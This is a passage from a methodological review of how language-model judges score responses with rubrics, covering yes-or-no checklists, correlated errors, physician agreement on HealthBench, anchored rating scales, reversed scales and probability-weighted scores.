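Someone first writes the checks, either one list for every response or a new list for each question, and gives each check a number of points. Faults get negative points. The judge then reads the response and answers yes or no to every check, usually in a separate call for each. *RubricEval* is one of several tests that favour separate calls: *RubricEval* (2026) found them more accurate than one pass through the whole list, though slower and more expensive. Finally, a program adds up the points for every yes and divides by the most points a response could earn:

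$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of points for check $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. Suppose an answer about chest pain can earn 9 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 6 for advising against driving and 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and loses 8 for suggesting rest at home. An answer that meets only the first two checks scores 15/20, or 0.75. If it also suggests rest at home, it scores 7/20, or 0.35.

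Ten yes-or-no checks worth one point each give eleven possible totals, and the judge never has to tell a 6 from a 7. A single check loses a lot of detail because it has only two levels, but the total can recover that detail if the checks differ in difficulty. If any decent response passes all ten, most responses will score 10. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, found that judges from the Qwen family often marked broad criteria as satisfied by both good and bad medical answers, which produced many ties. Criteria written for the particular question separated the answers better.

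### How errors add up

Suppose each of ten checks is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the variance of the total is $10\times0.1\times0.9=0.9$, so its standard deviation is about 0.95 points. That is roughly a tenth of the range. If the errors all occur together, a response that deserves 10 gets either 10 or 0, and the standard deviation is 3. For such a response, with a correlation of $\rho$ between any two errors, the general formula is

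$$\mathrm{SD}=\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 1.31 |
| 0.3 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 3.00 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes a good part of the benefit of using ten checks. Errors also pull totals towards the middle. If each check has a 10% error rate, a response that meets $T$ checks scores $0.9T+0.1(10-T)=1+0.8T$ on average, so a real gap of three points shrinks to 2.4. Evaluators can correct for this if they know the error rates.

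Some projects pass a response only if it meets every check, instead of adding up the results. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* that small error rates then matter a great deal. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good responses, independently, only about 60% of good responses pass all ten. In one of their tests, allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%.

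The results also suggest that errors on different checks are not independent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 applied ten general checks to 40 answers from RAGTruth, a set of answers that people had checked for unsupported claims. People had accepted all 40, but the three strictest checks failed about 21, 16 and 12 of them. If those failures were independent, at most 22% of the answers would have passed all three, but 34% passed all ten. The failures must therefore have fallen on the same answers, probably because an answer that combines several passages breaks more than one of these checks. This clustering helps when a response has to pass every check, but it makes the sum of the checks noisier.

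### Physicians and judges on HealthBench

HealthBench, published by OpenAI in 2025, uses yes-or-no criteria to grade medical advice. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) put the total at 48,562 criteria in their survey of rubric methods, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*.

To check the judge, physicians also gave their own yes-or-no verdicts on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They answered yes 77% of the time, so two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance alone. Their kappa is therefore only about 0.36.

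GPT-4.1, the original judge, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. F1 combines the share of a judge's yes verdicts that are right with the share of true yeses it finds, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for yes and no. Between physicians, macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation, so GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, though neither level of agreement was very high.

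Differences in the physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variance in their verdicts. Missing or ambiguous context mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Clearer test conversations would therefore probably remove some of the disagreement.

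Recent judges do better on a related test. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese health care and compared nine judge set-ups with 997 physician verdicts, after physicians and researchers had settled any disagreements. The judges' balanced F1 scores ranged from 0.795 (GPT-6.1-Sol) to 0.851 (Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning switched off), compared with 0.756 between two physicians. The physicians' score used their individual verdicts from before disagreements were settled, so the results don't show that the judges are better than physicians.

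The average error in the score for a whole conversation was 0.144 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.261 for GPT-6.1-Sol, on a scale where 1 is full marks. This difference is much larger than the one in F1, which could happen if GPT-6.1-Sol's errors mostly went in one direction or fell on criteria worth many points. Agreement on individual criteria therefore isn't enough to validate a total score. When Qwen3.8-27B graded the same responses again on unchanged criteria, 7.3% of its verdicts flipped.

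### Yes-or-no answers against graded ratings

The usual argument for yes-or-no checks is that people and models can more easily tell whether a fault is present than how bad it is. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) uses yes or no for criteria that even experts found hard to score on five levels. But people disagree about yes-or-no questions too. In *VideoWeaver* (2026), all three annotators gave the same label to 67% of yes-or-no items about generated videos. The average pair agreed about 78% of the time, because one of the three pairs still agrees when the annotators split. *VideoWeaver* used these labels to diagnose faults but relied on human rankings for its final comparison of systems.

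Chen and colleagues cite Mallinar and colleagues (2026) in support of yes-or-no criteria over Likert ratings, which often run from 1 to 5. Better agreement alone would be weak support, since two levels leave fewer ways to disagree than five. In *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged long research reports against 2,593 expert-written criteria, answering "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied". Their macro F1 against human experts was 0.53–0.57 with three verdicts and 0.72–0.76 with two. But Sharma and colleagues got the two verdicts by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which removes every disagreement between those two categories, so the gain doesn't show that the judges read the reports any better.

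*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by using both kinds of rating for the same 250 responses to written instructions. Three experts had rated each response from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it followed each part of the instruction. The judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Across these responses and a collection of student essays, simpler questions did not reliably increase the judges' agreement with human raters.

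On one set of essays, one study compared a single overall grade with separate grades for qualities such as ideas and organisation, with three example essays in each prompt. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.39 for the overall grade and 0.47–0.55 for the separate grades. Llama's was 0.57 for the overall grade and 0.49–0.55 for the separate grades, so splitting the grade helped only GPT-4o. Each quality still received a graded score, so the study doesn't test yes-or-no answers.

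Asgari and colleagues tested the same checks in three formats: a yes-or-no list, a single paragraph, and a set of 1–5 scores that each had to reach 4. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used each format to judge 72 reports on security flaws in made-up cloud systems. Of these reports, 24 were correct and 48 contained a planted error.

| Checks | Correct reports passed: yes-or-no list | Paragraph | 1–5 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
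| Six, written by hand | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Twelve, written by a model | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

Every version caught all the planted errors. The differences between versions came almost entirely from the content of the criteria rather than their format, because the model had written checks for things the task never required, such as advice on fixing the flaws. Who wrote the criteria also mattered in *RubricBench* (2026). When Gemini chose between pairs of responses, its accuracy was 83% with human-written criteria but 54% with generated ones, barely better than guessing.

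Specific checks made the judges' pass rates more similar. With the six hand-written checks, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 all passed 96–100% of the correct reports. The judges also rated general qualities such as completeness from 1 to 5, with a 5 needed to pass. On that scale, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

Format made little difference except on RAGTruth, where Sonnet passed 41% of the acceptable responses when given ten separate checks and 75% when given the same checks as one paragraph. The single paragraph apparently made Sonnet less likely to fail an otherwise faithful answer over a small breach.

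Splitting a factual judgement into separate checks can also make it less accurate. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), four judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, decided whether reference texts supported an answer. On ASQA, a dataset of questions that need long answers, one overall judgement was 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate than checking the answer's claims separately. It was also more accurate on a second dataset, but on a third, separate checks did at least as well for every judge.

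### RAND's five methods

Dev and colleagues compared five ways of using a rubric. The simplest uses a single prompt to get one score. The list-of-items method, the only one described as yes-or-no scoring, uses a separate call for each item and adds up the answers. In criteria decomposition, a model splits the rubric into weighted parts. In metaprompting, a model rewrites the rubric. The fifth method uses a program called DSPy to search for better instructions.

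The list-of-items method was tested on two benchmarks. BioTAQ has 48 answers to biology questions, which three doctoral-level biologists graded against lists of 1 to 22 items. TwistDNA has 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA, graded on RAND's 0–6 scale. The table gives the normalized mean absolute error (nMAE) against the experts' grades.

| Judge | BioTAQ, one prompt | BioTAQ, item by item | TwistDNA, one prompt | TwistDNA, item by item |
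|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |

On BioTAQ, item-by-item scoring helped the three weaker judges and slightly hurt the two stronger ones, though most of these differences are within the margin of error. It also made the judges' errors much more similar, ranging from 0.136 to 0.155. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models do poorly when they have to handle many criteria at once.

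On TwistDNA, item-by-item scoring was worse for all five judges. An agent's progress may be easier to assess from the whole record than through separate questions about each step.

Criteria decomposition did worse still. Errors rose from 0.119–0.136 with one prompt to 0.136–0.180 with decomposition on student essays, and from 0.098–0.146 to 0.196–0.387 on HarmBench. RAND chose the weights for the parts using 85 artificial examples, and Dev and colleagues suspect that these weights did not suit the real responses.

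They recommend the single prompt as the default. Their main result, that it reduces error by 9 to 25 percentage points, is a comparison with weaker judge models, not with yes-or-no checks. The five judges are also old by late 2026. The strongest of them gained least from separate items on BioTAQ, so newer judges may not need separate items, but nobody has repeated the comparison with newer judges.

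### Why factual checks look more reliable

Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash judge the same chatbot replies on four graded criteria, such as naturalness, and one yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy. It matched the reference 38–58% of the time on the graded criteria and 87% of the time on factual accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against reading this gap as a strong case for yes-or-no scoring. Factual accuracy differs from naturalness in content as well as format, and with only one yes-or-no criterion, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

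Chance also explains part of the gap. The kappa for factual accuracy was 0.642, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 64% agreement. Gemini 3 Flash was less accurate on another set of yes-or-no questions, matching the human graders 78% of the time on whether chemistry students' answers contained particular points.

Yes-or-no criteria don't always remove differences in strictness between judges. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges score reports from AI research tools against 931 yes-or-no criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave OpenAI's tool an average of 0.620 and Grok 3's tool 0.579, a gap of 0.041. Gemini 3 Flash was more lenient with both, giving them 0.771 and 0.618, a gap of 0.153. The judges disagreed on 28% of criteria about critical analysis but on only 14–15% of those about listing items or about depth.

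One recommendation is to use yes-or-no criteria where there is a defensible threshold and graded levels where differences of degree matter. This is more useful than preferring one format in general.

### Severity, weights and qualities that don't split

A harmless slip and a lethal overdose both fail a check such as "contains no dosage errors". Points can give one check more weight than another, but they don't record how badly a response fails a particular check. Partial credit records some of that difference, and it changes the scores. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, Google's research tool scored 67.7% when a partly satisfied criterion earned half its points and 61.5% when it earned none. Writers can also add a second check for the serious cases, such as "contains a dosage error that could cause harm".

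The points assigned to each check are often little more than guesses. Hisada and colleagues found HealthBench rubrics that gave +7 and −10 for the same advice to stop a medication, and one that took away 8 points for desirable first aid. Very unequal points also lose much of the noise reduction that comes from averaging many checks. If one check is worth 10 points and nine are worth 1 each, and each has an independent 10% chance of error, the total has a standard deviation of 16.5% of the maximum, compared with 9.5% for ten equal checks. That is about as noisy as a total from three equal checks.

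A heavily weighted check can also be wrong for the setting. In one HealthBench conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, a check worth 9 points required telling the user to call the Brazilian emergency numbers. After the conversation was translated into Japanese, none of 54 responses passed this check. When it was changed to require Japan's emergency number (119), 48 of them passed. One response from Claude Opus 5.5 rose from a score of 0.51 to 0.84 when this verdict and three others were changed. The judge had applied the original check correctly, so measuring the judge's reliability would not have revealed the problem.

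Some qualities don't divide into parts that a judge can check separately. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), a judge agreed with three human annotators on checklist items about as well as the annotators agreed with one another (kappas of 0.60 to 0.70, against 0.62 among the annotators). Agreement was lowest on some items about style, where the annotators also disagreed among themselves. A yes-or-no question about style still leaves the judge to decide what counts as a yes. An essay can also contain a thesis, evidence and a conclusion and still be unconvincing because they don't fit together. To catch this, a checklist would need an item on how well the parts fit, which requires the kind of overall judgement the checklist was meant to replace.

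## Written descriptions of the score levels

Some qualities can't be split into yes-or-no checks, so the judge still has to choose a number from a scale. Anchors, the descriptions or examples attached to the levels, are meant to guide that choice. Judges do clearly better when the prompt names the quality to be graded and includes the correct answer, if there is one. The evidence that they also need a description of every level is weaker and depends on the task.

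### How an anchor works

Two raters can perceive a response identically and still score it differently if they place the boundaries between levels differently. Suppose sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of responses, and two judges measure it without error. The first judge moves up a level at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the second at 0.25, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85. They disagree on the 20% of responses that fall between their cut-offs for the same level, and the second judge's average score is 0.2 of a level lower.

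An anchor ties the cut-off between scores to something that different judges can find in the text. "Moderately sycophantic" leaves each judge to decide where the cut-off is, whereas "says that the user's false claim is probably true" leaves little to decide. Anchors can't help a judge that misreads the response, though, and judges may agree on cut-offs that differ from the ones people use.

### Scales anchored in behaviour

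Psychologists developed written descriptions of score levels to rate people at work. In *Retranslation of Expectations* (1963), Smith and Kendall set out what became the behaviourally anchored rating scale, which replaces labels such as "good" and "poor" with short examples of what an employee might do.

To build such a scale, people who know the job first supply examples of good and bad conduct. The designers sort these into groups, such as dealing with customers, and define each group. Experts then sort the examples again without seeing the first result. The designers keep only the examples that a required share of the experts, often 50–75%, put back in their original group. The experts also rate how effective the behaviour in each remaining example is, usually on a five- to nine-point scale. Examples that all the experts rate similarly become the anchors.

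These steps remove examples that could illustrate two qualities and examples that people place at different levels. Someone writing a judge's rubric could run a similar test with little effort by shuffling the anchors, asking a few people to put them back in order, and rewriting any they mix up.

Reviewers did not find these scales clearly better than plain ones. Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis (1975) concluded that the scales' strength may come mainly from the careful choice of qualities to rate, rather than from the descriptions attached to the numbers. Their review and Kingstrom and Bass (1981) both found that ratings could still be unreliable or too lenient, or fail to separate one quality from another.

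### A vague scale rewritten

*PersistBench* uses three levels for helpful use of memory but five for sycophancy, on the grounds that degrees of severity are more meaningful for safety problems. Those degrees are useful only if judges can tell them apart. The table shows a vague sycophancy scale and a rewritten version for tests in which the user states something false.

| Score | Vague label | Anchor |
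|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not sycophantic | Says that the user's claim is false |
| 2 | Slightly sycophantic | Says that the claim is probably false |
| 3 | Moderately sycophantic | Takes no position on the claim |
| 4 | Very sycophantic | Says that the claim is probably true |
| 5 | Extremely sycophantic | Says that the claim is true, or gives advice that assumes it is |

All five anchors describe only the response's position on the false claim, so they don't overlap. The judge's instructions are to score the final position if the position changes during the response, and to return "not applicable" instead of a number if the user made no false claim.

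Praise needs its own scale. A response might call the user brilliant and then say the claim is false. On the vague scale, one judge might give it a 1 for the correction and another a 3 for the flattery. On the anchored scale it gets a 1, and the flattery affects only the score for praise. A description such as "agrees with some false claims and is rather flattering" would bring the problem back because it doesn't cover a response that flatters heavily but concedes nothing.

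The *Salamandra Technical Report* separates qualities in this way. Its judge, Prometheus-2 8x7B, scored paraphrases for accuracy, completeness and grammar on separate five-level scales, with a description for each level. The disadvantage is that each scale measures less. For example, the rewritten sycophancy scale would miss a chatbot that praises a bad poem.

### Generic descriptions and missing examples

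Some of the best evidence for specific anchors comes from school essays. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (Huynh, Guerin and Callwood, 2026) mainly studies interviews for health-care courses, but it also tests its rubrics on two sets of essays from ASAP, a public collection. Llama 4 Maverick scored each quality of an essay, such as ideas or organisation, in a separate call. The standard prompt contained a detailed rubric and three scored examples. The table gives the quadratic weighted kappa against human scores, averaged over the qualities.

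| Prompt | Essays on patience (0–3) | Essays on laughter (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rubric, three examples | 0.638 | 0.663 |
| Generic rubric, three examples | 0.561 | 0.543 |
| Detailed rubric, no examples | 0.508 | 0.503 |
| One human rater against another | 0.620 | 0.530 |

The generic rubric described every level, but with phrases such as "exceptional performance" that could apply to any quality of any essay. The drop therefore shows the value of specific descriptions over generic ones. On the patience essays, however, agreement about writing conventions rose slightly, from 0.615 to 0.639, perhaps because a judge can recognise spelling mistakes without specific descriptions.

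Scored examples are anchors too, and removing them did more harm than making the rubric generic. The choice of examples also matters. On one interview question, Llama 3.1 405B had a kappa of 0.215 without examples, 0.280 with three high-scoring ones, and 0.363 with one low, one medium and one high. Adding a fourth example reduced it to 0.329, and the researchers noticed that with four or more examples, the scores moved towards that of the last one. This anchoring effect, the pull of a number seen earlier, can undo some of the benefit of the examples.

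### When the official answer is enough

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, got a very different result with questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, graded answers to twelve questions with the full rubric, then without its criteria and levels, and finally without the official answer as well.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) between the six judges was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer, so the criteria and levels did not measurably improve agreement. When the official answer was also removed, the ICC fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

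An official answer is an anchor because it shows what full marks look like. Nine of the twelve questions had one, most of them in subjects such as geography, civics and chemistry, where other descriptions can add little to it. The other three were essay tasks. Six sets of model-written answers received almost the same marks on the essays under every version of the rubric, so the essays can't show whether descriptions help with prose.

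Removing the official answer also did more harm on some questions than on others. Only five questions had separated the model-written answers well to begin with. Two of these, one in mathematics and one in civics, still did so without the official answer, presumably because the judges could work it out themselves. On the questions where the judges needed the official answer to check a response, the spread of the marks fell to 30–36% of its original value. Lin had no human markers, so the ICC measures only how well the judges agreed with one another.

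*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) compares scores from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with human ratings. The two models scored responses from BiGGen-Bench, a collection of varied tasks in which each item has its own five-level rubric. The table shows the correlation between the human ratings and the average of five scores from each judge.

| Prompt contains | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
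|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Here the criteria mattered more than the reference answer. For both judges, removing both caused a larger loss than the sum of the losses from removing each alone, which suggests that each can partly replace the other. A rubric written for a single item often describes much of what a good response should contain, which a judge could also get from a reference answer.

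GPT-4o's agreement with itself hardly changed, although its correlation with human scores dropped by 0.18. Krippendorff's alpha over its five scores was 0.908 with both kinds of guidance and 0.896 with neither.

### When detailed descriptions add little

In *Evaluating the Evaluator* (AAAI 2025), Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues separately tested the effects of naming a quality and describing it. They used eight datasets with human ratings of 34 qualities. In one prompt they asked only how good the response was, in another they named the quality, and in the longest they also defined it and described the score levels. None of the prompts included a reference answer. The table shows the average correlation with human ratings.

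| Judge | General quality | Named quality | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, naming the quality raised the correlation by 0.054, and the full rubric added only another 0.001. This fits the old reviews of workplace scales, which gave more credit to the choice of qualities than to the descriptions. The two smallest judges, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, gained 0.05 to 0.06 from the full rubric, while Phi-3 did worse with it.

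The effect of the full rubric varied by task more than the averages show. On two collections of generated stories, it raised the average correlation from 0.273 to 0.340 and from 0.262 to 0.318. On news summaries, the correlation rose only from 0.369 to 0.376. The stories are rated on unusual qualities such as surprise and empathy, which people may understand in many ways, whereas models have probably learned what "fluent" means.

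The wording of the descriptions may also partly explain the small gains. One rubric for rating a story's logic defines a 3 as a story that "roughly makes sense" and a 4 as one that "largely makes sense" apart from one or two things. A judge can count the one or two things, but "roughly" adds no information to the number 3. The experiment tested rubrics like this one, so it doesn't show whether more precise descriptions would help more.

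These experiments suggest that anchors help most when they provide information the judge couldn't have inferred, such as an exam board's standard for a particular essay task. GPT-4 Turbo improved almost not at all on average when given full rubrics for mostly familiar qualities, while Llama 4 Maverick performed considerably worse when a generic rubric replaced the one written for the task.

### Every level, or only the ends

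Yamauchi and colleagues also removed some of the level descriptions on BiGGen-Bench. With only levels 1 and 5 described, the judges' scores correlated with human ratings at least as well as with all five described, and repeated scores remained consistent. The researchers question whether the middle descriptions are needed. The result gives some support to scales like Petri's, where the sample dimensions define only the ends.

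But neither correlation nor consistency shows whether the middle levels are in the right place. Suppose people score five responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge scores them 1, 3, 4, 5 and 5. The correlation is 0.94, although the three middle scores are each a level too high. If a score of 4 or more counts as a failure, the judge reports three failures instead of two. When a cut-off decides the result, as Bloom's 7 out of 10 does, it makes sense to describe at least the levels on either side of it. The two judge models in the experiment are also old by now.

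In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found that the benefit of longer prompts depended on the task. They tested ten newer judges: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM-5.3. The judges rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity, and the researchers compared these ratings with the average rating from 10 to 15 people per sentence. The shortest prompt gave only a brief instruction and the scale. The next added more detailed instructions and three examples. The longest also described every level, set out scoring principles and a reasoning procedure, and gave more examples.

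For sentiment, alpha against the human ratings stayed at 0.963–0.964 with every prompt. For toxicity, it rose from 0.910 with the shortest prompt to 0.916 and then 0.941 as the prompts got longer. Most of that gain came from one of the four scales, which ran from −3 to 3. Judges overrated toxicity on this scale, as Jo and colleagues' judges did on scales with negative numbers, and the longer prompts corrected much of the error. The longest prompt changed several things at once, so the gain can't be attributed to the level descriptions alone.

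Detailed instructions can also make a judge stricter without making it more accurate. The same judges decided whether 600 answers to very hard exam questions matched the official answers, and were right 96.5% of the time on average. Wrong answers that they accepted made up 81.3% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. Because an average judge made only about 21 errors, this difference amounts to roughly six answers in 600.

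### Clearer wording can leave people behind

Disagreement between judges can show which parts of a rubric are unclear. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, used it to choose what to rewrite. Their judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They split each rubric into clauses and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the most disputed ones, using cases on which the judges had disagreed and adding examples of clear passes and failures on which they had agreed. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other clauses in the same way.

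On news summaries from SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha between the judges by 0.069, while the control edits barely raised it. The rank correlation with expert ratings changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval of −0.037 to 0.021. This correlation was slightly higher with the control edits, at 0.516 against 0.494, though that difference could be chance. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the rewriting produced no clear gain in either kind of agreement.

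Opus made its edits without access to the human ratings. The edits could lead the judges to interpret the rubric the same way, but nothing ensured that the experts interpreted it as the judges did.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found a similar gap on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, all received the same level descriptions. The average quadratic kappa was 0.38 between judges but only 0.18 between judges and the human labels. Human raters reached 0.50 when each was compared with the average of the others.

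In six of seven sets of graded items, these judges gave lower scores on average than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that human raters may follow conventions that no rubric states. Part of the gap may also come from the wording, because the judges read rubrics the researchers had adapted, while the human raters had the originals. If unwritten conventions are the cause, rewording the descriptions won't reveal them, but examples scored by the same raters might. That could also explain why removing scored examples from the ASAP prompts did more harm than making the rubric generic.

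### Turning the scale upside down

If a judge follows the anchors, the numbers attached to them shouldn't matter. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* tests this by reversing the scale, so that "5 = excellent" becomes "1 = excellent" while the criteria stay the same. The researchers then convert each reversed score $s^{r}$ back to the normal direction:

$$\tilde{s}^{\,r}=(s_{\min}+s_{\max})-s^{r}$$

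On a 1–5 scale, a reversed score $s^{r}$ converts back to $6-s^{r}$. A judge that gives a response a 4 on the normal scale should give it a 2 on the reversed one, which converts back to 4. If it gives a 4 on both scales, the reversed score converts to 2.

Some scores would change even if the judge saw the normal prompt twice. The researchers therefore ran the normal prompt a second time and measured how often its scores matched exactly, $A_{\text{floor}}$. They subtracted from this the share that matched after reversal, $A_{\text{flip}}$:

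$$\Delta=A_{\text{floor}}-A_{\text{flip}}$$

The correction can change which judge looks better. On SummEval, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 had similar shares of scores that matched after reversal, at 80.8% and 81.9%. When the prompt didn't change, Gemma repeated 97.7% of its scores and GPT-5.4 repeated 86.2%. Reversal therefore lowered Gemma's agreement by 16.9 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by 4.2.

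The experiment tested seven judges at temperature 0 on five benchmarks. JudgeBench tests whether responses are correct, and RewardBench covers helpfulness and safety. MT-Bench used a 1–10 scale, and the others used 1–5. The table shows the loss of agreement in percentage points.

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.9 | 12.3 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
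| gpt-oss-120B | 7.7 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.9 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.9 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.2 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

Agreement fell below the judge's own test-retest agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations, and by more than two points in 30 of them. MT-Bench has ten levels, so its losses are not comparable with the rest. Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen3.5-122B lost more agreement than the 27B model in the same family on four of the five benchmarks.

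Some of the small differences are uncertain. On JudgeBench and RewardBench, the match rates for the three OpenAI models accessed through an API (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4) are consistent with samples of only about 60 responses. At that size, GPT-5.4's loss of 1.7 points on RewardBench would correspond to a single response.

Describing every score level did not clearly stop judges from relying on the numbers. BiGGen-Bench describes each of its five levels, while the SummEval prompt labelled only the ends, as "very poor" and "excellent". The average loss was 8.2 points on BiGGen-Bench and 9.4 on SummEval, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

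The kind of quality being judged seemed to matter more. On SummEval, six of the seven judges, all but GPT-5.4, lost the least on consistency, which they could check against the source article, and the most on coherence or relevance. The researchers suggest that a judge relies less on the numbers when it has something external to check. They also point out that safety, which has fairly explicit criteria, was among the most affected categories on BiGGen-Bench.

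An instruction in the prompt could have inflated the losses. The normal SummEval prompt tells the judge to give a 5 only when it is hard to find any flaw. According to the paper, the reversed prompt differed only in its score scale, so it is unclear whether the researchers also changed that instruction. If they didn't, the reversed prompt contradicted itself, and some of the lost agreement is due to that contradiction.

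Reversal mattered much less for ranking whole systems. After the same correction for repeatability, the rank correlation between the two directions on SummEval fell by at most 0.03 for six of the judges and by 0.085 for GPT-4o-mini.

The proposed remedy is to score each response on both the normal and the reversed scale, convert the reversed score back to the normal scale, and average the two. Compared with a single score on the normal scale, this improved the rank correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, usually by 0.01 to 0.02. On the three benchmarks that test which of two responses is better, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations.

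But averaging any two scores reduces noise and breaks ties. For a fairer test, the researchers compared the mixed average with the average of two normal scores and the average of two reversed scores, using the four open-weight judges on all five benchmarks. The mixed average did not clearly beat both in any of the 20 combinations of judge and benchmark. On RewardBench, Gemma's accuracy with the mixed average was 2.8 points higher than with two normal scores, but only 0.2 points higher than with two reversed scores, so almost all of the gain came from the reversed prompt working better there. Reversing the scale is therefore more useful for testing a judge than for correcting its scores.

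## How the score is asked for and read from the output

After choosing a scale and its descriptions, a designer still has to decide how to get a score from the judge. Most programs use the number the judge writes, but the probabilities of the other numbers it could have written also carry information. The score depends too on the text before it, such as an explanation or a score for something else.

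### Three ways to read one judgement

Suppose a judge on a 1–5 scale is about to write its score, and the model gives levels 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. At temperature 0 it writes 3, the most likely level. A program that asks many times at temperature 1 and averages the replies gets about 3.6. If the program can see the probabilities, it gets the same figure from a single call:

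$$0.5\times3+0.4\times4+0.1\times5=3.6$$

In practice, some of the probability goes to tokens that aren't scores, so the program divides by the total for the permitted levels:

$$\bar{s}=\frac{\sum_k k\,p(k)}{\sum_k p(k)}$$

Suppose that for a second response the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on levels 3, 2 and 1. The judge writes 3 for both responses, but the weighted means are 3.6 and 2.4. A five-level scale can therefore record differences smaller than a level, but only if the model spreads its probability over several levels. If nearly all of it falls on 3 for both responses, their weighted means will be almost the same.

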